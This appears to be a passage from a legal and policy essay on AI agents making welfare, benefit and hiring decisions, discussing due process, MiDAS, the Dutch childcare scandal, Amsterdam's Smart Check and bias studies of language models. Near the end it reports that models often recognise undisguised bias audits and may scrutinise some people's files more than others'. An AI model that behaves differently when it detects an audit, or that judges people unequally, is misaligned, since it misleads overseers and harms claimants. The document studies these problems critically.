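| AI agent | 6% | $3,000 | $60 | $10 | $50 |

The calculation favors the agent's hearing even though it leaves three times as many wrongful terminations as the official's. The agent's hearing also weakens the case for the official's, because once the city has it, adding an official would cost $150 and reduce errors from 6% to 2%, which is worth $120. A city that followed this calculation would therefore give everyone only the agent's hearing.

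Making decisions cheaper can also increase the number of wrongful ones, because the government can make more decisions. If an agent lets a city stop 10,000 people's benefits a year where its staff could manage 1,000, a 2% error rate means 200 wrongful terminations instead of 20, even though the calculation for each case is the same.

The dollar figure for the loss is also too simple. If the tenant misses two months' rent and her landlord evicts her, a cheque for that amount won't get her flat back. The calculation also treats a dollar as worth the same to her and to the city, when it is worth more to her. Raising the $3,000 to allow for this would make the answer depend mostly on the size of the increase.

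The calculation's largest omission is probably that one fault can affect thousands of people at once. It treats each error as independent of the others, which is roughly right for errors made by tired caseworkers. But if the agent misreads a common type of bank transfer, it may wrongly stop 5,000 people's benefits in one night. Giving each of them a hearing would cost $750,000, and each official would see only one of the odd-looking files. Testing the agent on a few hundred old cases might have exposed the fault for far less. Hearings also help only the people who ask for them, and some people never learn that they need to ask.

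### Michigan's MiDAS

This happened in Michigan between 2013 and 2015, with software much simpler than an AI agent. The state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors found it had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years, as Carr (2024) recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency wanted MiDAS, its automated system, to decide as much as possible without staff.

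MiDAS inferred fraud in two main ways. One was to compare people's claims with their wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread each total evenly across its weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 by mid-February and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in every week until the end of March, including the weeks when she claimed benefits. The other way was a questionnaire. Under the system's rules, giving certain multiple-choice answers or failing to reply led to a finding of fraud, according to the 2023 appeals ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*. It is hard to infer from an unanswered form that a person lied deliberately, as fraud requires.

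Claimants had many reasons not to answer the agency's questionnaires. In the main state lawsuit, they alleged that the agency sent the forms only to their online accounts, with no letter or email to alert them, and that the forms did not say what the agency suspected. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes two of their cases. Teddy Broe had stopped collecting benefits and no longer opened his account, so he missed the notices, and the agency assessed more than $8,000 in penalties and interest. Grant Bauserman saw his notices, which demanded $19,910, and protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund. Three months later it accepted that he had been eligible and had not misled anyone.

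On paper, Michigan gave claimants several ways to contest a finding of fraud. They had 30 days to protest, and could then go to an administrative judge, an appeals commission and the state courts. But if the state unemployment agency heard nothing for 30 days, the finding became final. In 2016, state auditors told the agency to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state also acknowledged nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

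Michigan's unemployment agency reversed 85% of 40,195 fully automated MiDAS fraud findings, and 44% of another 22,589 in which the system had also referred the case to an investigator, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Human involvement may account for some of the difference, though the cases that went to investigators could have been different from the start. Most accounts give MiDAS an error rate of 93%, which the Associated Press (2017) reported in January 2017. That figure covers only the first 22,427 fully automated findings the agency reviewed, of which it reversed 20,965.

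The reversal of a fraud finding does not prove that the claimant was innocent. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a method the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency dropped these findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures. Some of those claimants may have been working, but the agency had accused them without adequate evidence, which is unfair even to a person who turns out to be guilty.

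The same list gives a rough idea of how much hearings could have helped. In 15% of the reversals, staff reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, the agency had received relevant information after its decision. A decent hearing before the decision might have prevented most of these reversals. Hearings would have been a slow way to deal with the averaged wages, since thousands of people would each have had to bring payslips to disprove the same bad formula.

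The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. By then people had lost homes to foreclosure and cars to repossession. Carr reports that some went bankrupt and were still failing credit checks years later.

The courts were slow and never ruled directly on whether the system was lawful. In 2019 the federal appeals court let a claim proceed that alleged MiDAS had stopped benefits without notice or a hearing. It held that *Goldberg* applied whether a computer or a person had cut off the money, which is the clearest judicial statement that automation doesn't weaken the duty. But the four claimants left by 2023 had already finished collecting benefits when the agency accused them. It took their tax refunds, garnished their wages or denied them new benefits months or years later, after sending notices that they could appeal. In *Cahoo*, the court held that the two supervisors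 had immunity because *Goldberg* did not clearly cover this situation. It did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were adequate.

The claimants eventually did better in the state case. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the deadline for claims ran from the day the state first took someone's property, which meant Bauserman's and Broe's claims were in time but a third man's was not. The ruling also reduced the number of people who could share in a settlement, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). In 2022 the same court held, four to three, that people could sue the state for damages over a breach of due process. The court assumed the allegations were true in order to decide whether the claim could proceed. It did not find a violation, although Ho and colleagues describe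 the state courts as having found one.

The state then settled for $20 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records the final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. About 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people the system had accused shared the money, an average of about $6,700 each before lawyers' fees. Separately, the state had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, or about $520 each, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). The people in the settlement had probably suffered more than most, but the gap suggests that refunding what an agency took can fall far short of making up for the harm.

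### Arkansas, Idaho and Houston

In Arkansas, a state agency used software to set disabled people's home care hours. A state judge barred the agency from using it in 2018 because the agency had not properly consulted the public first, so a formula that determines benefits may need the same public process as a written rule. In Idaho, a federal judge held in 2016 that the state's formula for disabled adults' care budgets was too unreliable to satisfy due process, so due process covers the quality of the formula as well as notice and a hearing. In the Houston teachers' case, the judge said that a vendor may keep its formula secret, but that a school district may have to stop using secret scores for important decisions if teachers can't check them.

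### Citron's *Technological Due Process*

American law protects people from bad individual decisions with notice and hearings, and from bad rules by letting the public comment before an agency adopts them. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that automated systems bypass both protections. Programmers change policy when they translate it into code, and the public has no chance to comment on the changes. The code then decides individual cases, and a claimant at a hearing cannot find out which rule it applied. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

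She proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that the agency can include them in the notice. She also proposed that hearing officers learn about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer too much, and explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Agencies, she argued, should test their software, publish its code and avoid automating policies that the public has had no chance to comment on.

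Citron also saw the problem with applying *Mathews* one case at a time. An expert examination of the city's software might cost $50,000, which seems excessive in a dispute over $3,000, but if the same fault affects 5,000 people, that is $10 each. Her answer to the cost objection seems right, although a court hearing only the tenant's case may not know about the other 4,999 people.

Her remedies suit systems with fixed rules better than they suit AI agents. An expert could correct one of Colorado's wrong rules, but when the city's agent misclassifies a deposit, there may be no rule to correct, and the agent may treat a slightly different deposit differently. Testing is therefore more useful for agents than for fixed-rule systems, while reading the code is less useful.

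### What the US and Canada require

Some of these ideas became official requirements in April 2025, when the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. Before using high-impact AI, agencies must test it and assess its likely effects. They must then monitor it, train the staff who operate it and keep enough human oversight. People affected by its decisions should have timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

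The 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced also required agencies to notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, but M-25-21 doesn't list this among its minimum practices. Other laws usually require notice of the decision itself, so a person will know that she has lost a benefit but may not know to ask about the software. M-25-21 covers only federal agencies, so it would not have applied to Michigan's unemployment office and doesn't apply to the tenant's city. People normally can't sue to enforce an OMB memorandum, and Brookings found gaps in agencies' reports, which suggests that compliance is patchy.

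Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, is more specific about notice. Federal departments must tell people in plain language, before a decision, that an automated system will make it or help make it. They must also tell people how to challenge the result. Each department answers a published questionnaire that sorts its system into one of four levels, according to how serious and reversible the effects are. The requirements get stricter at each level, and at the top two a person must make the final decision.

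The Canadian approach seems better because it covers systems that assist an official as well as those that decide, so a department can't avoid it by having someone approve the system's output. It also ties the safeguards to what a person could lose, much as *Mathews* does, without putting a monetary value on the loss. But departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and the directive doesn't bind provinces or cities, which run most welfare programmes.

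### Are human officials any better?

People who defend automation can reply that human adjudication often fails the same standard. Ho and colleagues, who work with Stanford's RegLab, a group that studies how governments use technology, give some striking numbers:

- Federal auditors found that 45% of the food aid denials they checked for 2023 were wrong or procedurally defective, for example because the notice was inadequate. In 2019 the figure was 34%.
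- From 2010 to 2019, states met the federal quality standard for unemployment decisions only 52% of the time, although the standard lets a quarter of decisions fail.
- At the start of the pandemic, about one unemployment applicant in ten waited more than 70 days for a first payment.
- Researchers who made 2,000 calls to government offices in 2021 found that fewer than 40% of calls to unemployment agencies reached a person.

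Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, adds that some federal disability adjudicators grant 10% of claims and others grant 90%. Differences in their caseloads could explain part of that range, but surely not all of it.

Understaffing can deny people a hearing as effectively as software can. Missouri's food aid agency refused applicants who missed a required interview, but had so few staff that many people couldn't get one. One office had a line out of the door and a wait of more than two hours. A federal court ordered the agency to improve and monitored its progress. Ho and colleagues call this the flipside of Michigan, where the agency automated badly. Missouri's agency had barely modernised, but it also ended up refusing people arbitrarily.

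Engstrom points out that most of the well-known scandals, including Michigan's, came from simple hard-coded rules that one could print out and read, and he thinks retelling them won't help anyone regulate modern AI. That's fair as to the technology, since we can learn little from MiDAS about how often a current AI agent would misjudge a deposit. But MiDAS is still good evidence about notice, because a message in an account that nobody opens is useless whatever software wrote it.

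The comparison with human officials shows that a government may sometimes improve due process by automating. A tenant may be better off with an agent that answers the phone at midnight and finishes a case in a day instead of ten weeks, even if the agent makes some mistakes. But the comparison doesn't show that any particular agent is an improvement. Ho and colleagues conclude that agencies must measure error rates. Without an error rate, they argue, nobody can apply the second *Mathews* factor, so adopting an untested system that affects people's benefits probably violates due process. American courts have not adopted this as a general rule.

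Ho and colleagues themselves raise an objection to testing only the AI. If agencies must run expensive studies before they automate but never have to check their staff, they may keep a bad human system because nobody has measured it. They suggest matching the amount of testing to the stakes, exempting small pilots that have a fallback, and letting agencies measure their staff and software at the same time. They also show that such testing is possible. Congress's auditors began checking the accuracy of the US tax agency's telephone advice in the 1970s, and found that about 87% of answers were correct. The agency later built its own system of test calls. A 1989 trial of software to guide its staff seemed to improve accuracy by 21%, but the auditors noticed that nobody had checked whether staff were using the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to pay for more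 until the agency had tested the software further.

Testing would catch faults that individual hearings miss. Engstrom notes that appeals correct single errors but do little about a badly designed system. Under *Mathews*, however, the more accurate tests show the agent to be, the weaker the tenant's claim to a hearing. Suppose tests show that the city's agent is wrong in only 1% of terminations, and that a hearing would cut this to 0.5%. If each wrongful termination causes a loss of $3,000, a hearing would prevent an average loss of $15 and still cost $150.

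There are good reasons not to decide this by arithmetic alone. The 1% is an average over past cases, and it may not hold after the vendor updates the model or when an unusual kind of income becomes common. Hearings are one way a city would discover the change. Ho and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who objected soon after *Mathews* that due process protects people's dignity as well as the accuracy of decisions. A person who loses her rent money has some claim to be heard even if the city is usually right. That claim is weaker when a hearing means months of waiting for everyone else, so the city should probably keep paying her while she contests the decision and reserve officials' time for people who contest theirs.

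The Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) suggests a workable minimum. The federal disability agency had replaced much of its judges' discretion with a chart. A judge established a claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience, then used the chart to determine whether there were jobs the person could do. The Court upheld the chart, and Engstrom reads the case as allowing such rough algorithms as long as people can first present evidence about their own circumstances. On that reading, the city could have a general rule that unexplained deposits count as income, but its agent would have to ask the tenant for an explanation before applying it. The agent can do that easily by sending her a message and waiting for a reply. If she doesn't reply, the city should try a letter or a phone call before treating her silence as an answer.

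### What a grant-maker or an insurer owes

Private grant-makers can usually refuse an applicant without a hearing. Even if a grant-maker's published policy promises an appeal, the applicant can rarely enforce that promise in court.

An insurer owes much more, because the customer has paid for cover and has a contractual right to it. American law adds procedural duties to the contractual ones. Under the federal statute on employee benefits, a private employer's health plan must explain a refusal in writing and allow 180 days for an appeal. The person who hears the appeal must not have made the first decision or work for whoever did. If the plan decides to cut short a course of treatment it has approved, it must generally warn the patient early enough for her to appeal before the treatment stops. Patients can usually also take medical disputes to an independent reviewer.

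That is quite close to *Goldberg*, though the patient normally argues on paper and cannot question witnesses. The similarity suggests that a right to the money matters nearly as much as whether the payer is public. The main remaining difference is that Congress wrote these rules for health plans and could repeal them, while a government that gives people a legal right to a benefit owes them due process under the Constitution, even if the statute creating the benefit doesn't mention a hearing. Many other private payers have no equivalent rules.

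## Equal treatment

After her refusal, the tenant learns that her neighbour, who had the same arrears and a similar deposit, got the money. She might have any of three complaints:

- Intentional discrimination: the city or its agent refused her because of her race, sex or nationality.
- Unequal effects: the agent counts every deposit from a relative as income. This rule names no group, but it falls harder on immigrant families if they borrow from relatives more often. American lawyers call this disparate impact, and British lawyers call it indirect discrimination.
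- Failure to treat like cases alike: the agent counted her deposit and ignored her neighbour's, for no reason connected with the scheme. The two women could have the same race, sex and nationality.

The charity has the most freedom over consistency. It can help only one of two identical applicants because the money ran out or a trustee liked her letter. The city has less freedom, but its duty to be consistent is limited. The UK Supreme Court held in *Gallaher* (2018) that English administrative law has no separate principle of equal treatment, so an inconsistent decision is unlawful only if it is also irrational or breaches some other rule. Private bodies often have the same discrimination duties as governments, and in the United States they sometimes have stricter ones.

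### Griggs and Davis

*Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) concerned a North Carolina power company that required a high school diploma or passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better-paid jobs. Until 1965 the company had openly kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. Lower courts found that it did not adopt the new requirements in order to exclude them, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the workers. The Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers the consequences of a hiring rule as well as the motive. In North Carolina, 34% of white men but only 12% of Black men had finished high school, and the company had not shown that the diploma or the tests were related to the work.

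In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. challenged a verbal test under the Constitution. Black candidates failed the test about four times as often as white candidates. The Court held that this disparity was not enough, because the Constitution forbids only purposeful discrimination by government. It worried that a broader rule would threaten many taxes, welfare programmes and licensing laws that burden poor people more than rich people, and therefore Black people more on average.

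In 1972 Congress extended the employment part of the Civil Rights Act to state and local governments, so a city's hiring software must satisfy *Griggs* too. That part does not cover welfare payments. Another part of the Act bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes, and many agencies wrote regulations under it that covered unequal effects. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Court held that private people cannot sue to enforce those regulations. Americans rejected by a private company's hiring software can therefore sue over its unequal effects, but those rejected by a city's welfare software usually cannot.

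Purpose is also hard to prove. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court upheld a preference for veterans in Massachusetts government jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. It said challengers had to show that lawmakers acted because of the effect on women, not merely in spite of it. So a city that discovered its agent was refusing Black tenants more often than others, and kept using it to save money, might well comply with the Constitution, and its legal position would be even stronger if it had never checked.

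The reasoning in *Davis* fits AI agents poorly. The Court was protecting legislatures' choices, but if an agent gives weight to something no official told it to consider, there is no such choice to protect. There may also be nobody whose purpose a claimant can prove. If a lawyer submits the same file under two names and the agent refuses only the file with the Black-sounding name, that looks like blatant discrimination. Yet no official intended it, and American courts have not settled whether the law treats it as discrimination.

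### Enforcement since 2025

*Griggs* is still the law for employers, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. As the National Law Review explains, a worker first identifies a practice that causes unequal effects. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. If the employer shows this, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

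Who enforces this has changed. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order that made it federal policy to eliminate liability for unequal effects "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates job discrimination, then decided to close every pending complaint that rested only on unequal effects. It also began withdrawing from its own lawsuits, which the workers have continued without it, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive to Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. In December 2025 the Justice Department deleted the effects rule from its regulations on federally funded programmes.

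Cooley's *EEOC Issues New National Enforcement Plan* (2026) notes that the EEOC's June 2026 plan gives low priority to claims based on unequal effects but acknowledges that the statute includes them. That same month, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on unequal effects conflict with the statute and raise constitutional concerns. Neither document can repeal an act of Congress, and HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) points out that state and local laws also remain in force.

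One claimant has sued the EEOC for dropping an investigation. Seyfarth, in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), doubts that the lawsuit will change the agency's priorities but sees an opportunity for private lawsuits over hiring software. Those suits will be harder without the EEOC, which could demand records about everyone, because a rejected applicant knows only what the software did to her.

### A duty to look for bias

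Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires both public bodies and private businesses to avoid intentional discrimination and unjustified unequal effects. Under the public sector equality duty in section 149, public authorities must also have "due regard", in everything they do, to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that private organisations have no such duty, though the Act extends it to private bodies when they exercise public functions.

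The leading case on how the public sector equality duty applies to software is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, using software licensed from a subsidiary of the Japanese company NEC. Ed Bridges, whom the cameras had probably scanned twice in Cardiff, argued that the force had never found out whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities, though he did not allege that it did. A lower court saw "an air of unreality" in the complaint, since there was no firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the duty is meant to stop an authority from overlooking such information in the first place.

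The force had several answers, and the court rejected them all:

1. Two people, including at least one police officer, had to agree with a match before anyone acted on it. The court replied that people also misidentify faces, and that a human check on each match did not tell the force whether the software was biased.
2. NEC said that its training data was balanced, but it kept the details secret as commercially sensitive. The court found this understandable, but held that the force could not delegate its duty to a vendor.
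3. The project was only a trial. The court thought finding out was, if anything, more important before and during a trial.
4. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias.

The officer's figures show why the last answer failed. The system produced 124 alerts that wrongly picked out men and 84 that wrongly picked out women. Whether the error rate was higher for men or women depends on how many of each walked past, which nobody knew because the system deleted the faces it did not match. If 50,000 men and 50,000 women passed the cameras, the software wrongly picked out 0.25% of the men and 0.17% of the women. If the crowd was 70,000 men and 30,000 women, as it might be outside a stadium, the figures are 0.18% and 0.28%, and the error rate is higher for women.

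The National Physical Laboratory later obtained the missing information by testing the facial recognition software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. In 2023 it reported no significant difference by race or sex at strict matching settings, but more false matches for Black people at looser ones.

A council buying an AI agent would have similar work to do. Before a pilot, it would need to ask the vendor for bias tests and run its own if the vendor's answers were inadequate. It could not rely on the caseworker who approves the agent's drafts. Because the duty is continuing, it would also have to reassess the agent whenever the vendor replaced the underlying model. Testing an agent is easier than testing face recognition in one respect, because the council can take several hundred old files, change only the names, and compare the results without seeing the training data.

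The duty requires authorities only to take reasonable steps, and it governs the process rather than the result. A council that found a gap between groups and considered it carefully could keep using the agent, unless the gap amounted to unlawful discrimination. The duty is still a better rule for AI than *Davis*, which gives a city no reason to check for such gaps.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

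Article 27 of the EU's AI Act imposes a comparable duty. Before first using certain high-risk systems, an organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may be affected and what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to a regulator.

Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must do this assessment for nearly all the sensitive uses listed in the Act. These include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, whether the authority decides or someone else does so on its behalf. The tenant's city would therefore have to do an assessment. The charity would too if it handed out the city's money, but probably not if it gave away its own. Banks that score people's credit and companies that price life or health insurance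 must also do the assessment, so the division is not purely between public and private.

The duty was due to apply in August 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that lawmakers have since delayed the Act's high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date covers the listed uses, so it applies to the impact assessment.

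Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that AI agents do not automatically count as high-risk, because the classification depends largely on a system's intended use. A vendor might sell an agent for general office work, and a caseworker might then use it on benefit claims. The Act partly addresses this by treating an organisation that puts a general system to a high-risk use as the system's provider, with much heavier duties. But this depends on someone in the office noticing the change in use.

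### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax administration can reclaim it later. From 2013 the administration used a model trained on past claims to give each application a risk score, and staff checked the highest-scoring claims. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff did not see why a claim had scored highly.

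Nationality affects eligibility because many foreign parents need a residence permit to claim. But the administration could have checked the permit itself, and most foreign parents were entitled to the money. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in July 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that officials had used nationality to look for organised fraud, and that in 2018 they still held second-nationality records for 1.4 million Dutch citizens, years after they should have deleted them. In 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million.

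After a check, officials often treated a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The administration wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The compensation scheme has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims. This figure is higher partly because the scheme also covers people who suffered under overly harsh rules but were never accused of fraud.

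A parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020) that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax administration, because parliament had passed the harsh rules and the courts had upheld them for years. The government resigned in January 2021.

The model helped determine whom officials examined, but the rules and the officials' own decisions also contributed to these families' ruin. If a missing signature had led only to a reminder letter, biased selection would still have been wrong, but far less harmful. Anyone who read the model's list of inputs could have spotted this particular bias, because nationality was on it. But removing nationality is not enough to prevent bias, as Amsterdam found a few years later.

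### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to do a job its caseworkers did, picking out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not nationality, sex or age. It sent anyone who scored above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

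Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, persuaded the city to run tests on its data and share the totals. They show how the original model treated applicants with and without Dutch citizenship:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
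| Chance of a flag for someone with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |

A flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch, but the other measures were all worse for non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would fall evenly across groups.

That aim conflicts with another reasonable one, which is to give applicants with nothing wrong the same chance of a flag in both groups. The figures imply that investigators found nothing wrong with about 53% of the Dutch applications and 40% of the non-Dutch ones. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of each group. A Dutch applicant with nothing wrong then has a 19% chance of a flag (10 out of 53), and a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong has a 25% chance (10 out of 40). Unless the model never wrongly flags anyone, it cannot equalise both measures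 while the groups' underlying rates differ. Those rates are doubtful, because they come from caseworkers' past judgments, which may have been biased.

The city corrected the model by weighting past cases in its training data according to whether the applicant had a Western nationality. This nearly removed the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But when the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The city ended the pilot that November, after spending about €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on consultants.

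Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The pilot was small, so some of the gap between groups could be due to chance. The model also flagged too many people in every group, probably because over half of its training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. Whatever the cause, the city could predict little about how the model would behave after launch from the bias test it had passed beforehand.

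Stopping the pilot did not give applicants equal treatment either. The city went back to using its caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Jiahao Chen, a consultant quoted by the Pulitzer Center, asks why AI should have to meet a higher standard than people. It shouldn't, but the equality duty in *Bridges* also covers decisions made by people, so a council that knows its caseworkers are biased should investigate that too. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

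### Women's needs in care records

Software can also affect who gets help even when it doesn't score anyone. Social workers in England have begun using language models to summarise long case notes, and managers may rely on the summaries when they decide how much care a person needs. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether such summaries differ by sex. He took descriptions of 617 older people from a London council's records and made a second version of each, changing only the person's sex. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

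Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between the sexes in themes or word choice, but Google's Gemma did. Gemma used the word "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times against 276, and "complex" 167 times against 105. Given the same notes, it described a man as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" and a woman as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". The models rarely invented diagnoses, so the gap came mostly from leaving out women's problems.

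The overall differences were smaller than the examples suggest. Gemma's summaries contained about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. Rickman did not test whether managers would give the women less care. He also used Llama 3 to clean the records and swap the sexes, which could have favoured that model slightly if it summarises text in its own style more evenly. But the contrast between the two models is still useful to a buyer, because they came out in the same year and were similar in size, so a council could only have learned which one to avoid by testing them.

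### Tests of newer models

Those models date from 2024. The 2026 test closest to the tenant's case, *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), gave 14 models 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. The requests varied the explanation for the hardship and the claimant's name, to suggest race and sex. The models slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants when rating requests one at a time, but put Asian claimants slightly below white ones when ranking requests side by side.

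The models also divided $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests differed only in the names, most models split the money equally almost every time. When the requests also described different situations, which made the test less obvious, the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102.

Blame mattered much more than race or sex. Claimants whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more on average than those whose trouble came from a choice, such as quitting a job. People who attributed their trouble to drinking got $795 less if they did not mention getting treatment. A charity may prefer blameless applicants if its purposes allow it, but if the city's scheme asks only about arrears and income, an agent that marks the tenant down for quitting her job is treating like cases differently.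 A test for race and sex bias would not detect this.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the racial pattern appears elsewhere. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 racial differences they had planned to test was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage a candidate got from being listed first was about as large as any racial difference they measured, or larger. The results are reassuring about large racial gaps but cannot rule out small ones, and the requests signalled race only through names.

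Tests of models on medical cases are less reassuring about sex. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) switched the patient's sex in emergency cases and compared how urgent five models rated each version, across 374,275 evaluations. Every model changed its rating in more than 5% of cases, and more often than random variation would explain. GPT-4.1-Nano did so in 9.9% of cases but favoured neither sex by much overall, so group averages would make it look nearly fair. A buyer therefore needs to compare files that differ only in the person's sex, as well as group averages.

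A council testing its agent for bias also needs to disguise the comparison. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models in an open question what a set of matched applications was for, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the set was disguised. A council that followed *Bridges* by sending its agent two identical files with different names, one after the other, might learn only that the agent can recognise a test. It would do better to mix altered files into ordinary work over several weeks. It should also test the agent's whole process, because these studies mostly examined single answers, and an agent might search some people's bank statements more thoroughly than others' before giving an answer.

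### Ideological neutrality

The United States has created a different kind of equality duty for government AI, one that concerns opinions. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The White House budget office, OMB, issued instructions for carrying it out in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Language models that federal agencies buy must be "truth-seeking", meaning accurate and open about uncertainty, and they must be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

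Agencies enforce this through contracts. They must obtain documents about how the model works and its permitted uses, and give staff a way to report biased answers. They can ask for more, including the vendor's bias tests and the standing instructions it gives the model. A vendor that refuses to fix a violation can lose the contract. The rule exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them anyway. The Pentagon issued its own purchasing guidance in October 2026 (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

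This duty applies only to government AI. A private company can buy a chatbot that argues for socialism or against abortion, and the First Amendment protects much of what the chatbot's maker wants it to say. The best argument for treating government differently is that it acts in everyone's name. A civil servant should not lecture a citizen about politics when answering a question about a tax form, and a single model might answer millions of such questions. The rule also leaves developers free to sell whatever they like to everyone else, and its openness requirement would be useful even to people who dislike the rule's politics.

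The main argument against it is that officials must decide what counts as neutral, and the order already favors one side by listing "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases to exclude, as Crowell's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes. A later president could list patriotism or free markets with as much justification. The memo sets no score that a model must reach, so a vendor may not know whether it complies until an official complains. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to "unbiased AI principles" in a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns* (2026).

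Another objection is constitutional. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups to adopt its views on prostitution in order to receive money for fighting AIDS. The precedent seems weak here because the memo covers only the product the government buys. But separate versions of a model cost money to build and test, so a vendor might give everyone the version federal officials prefer.

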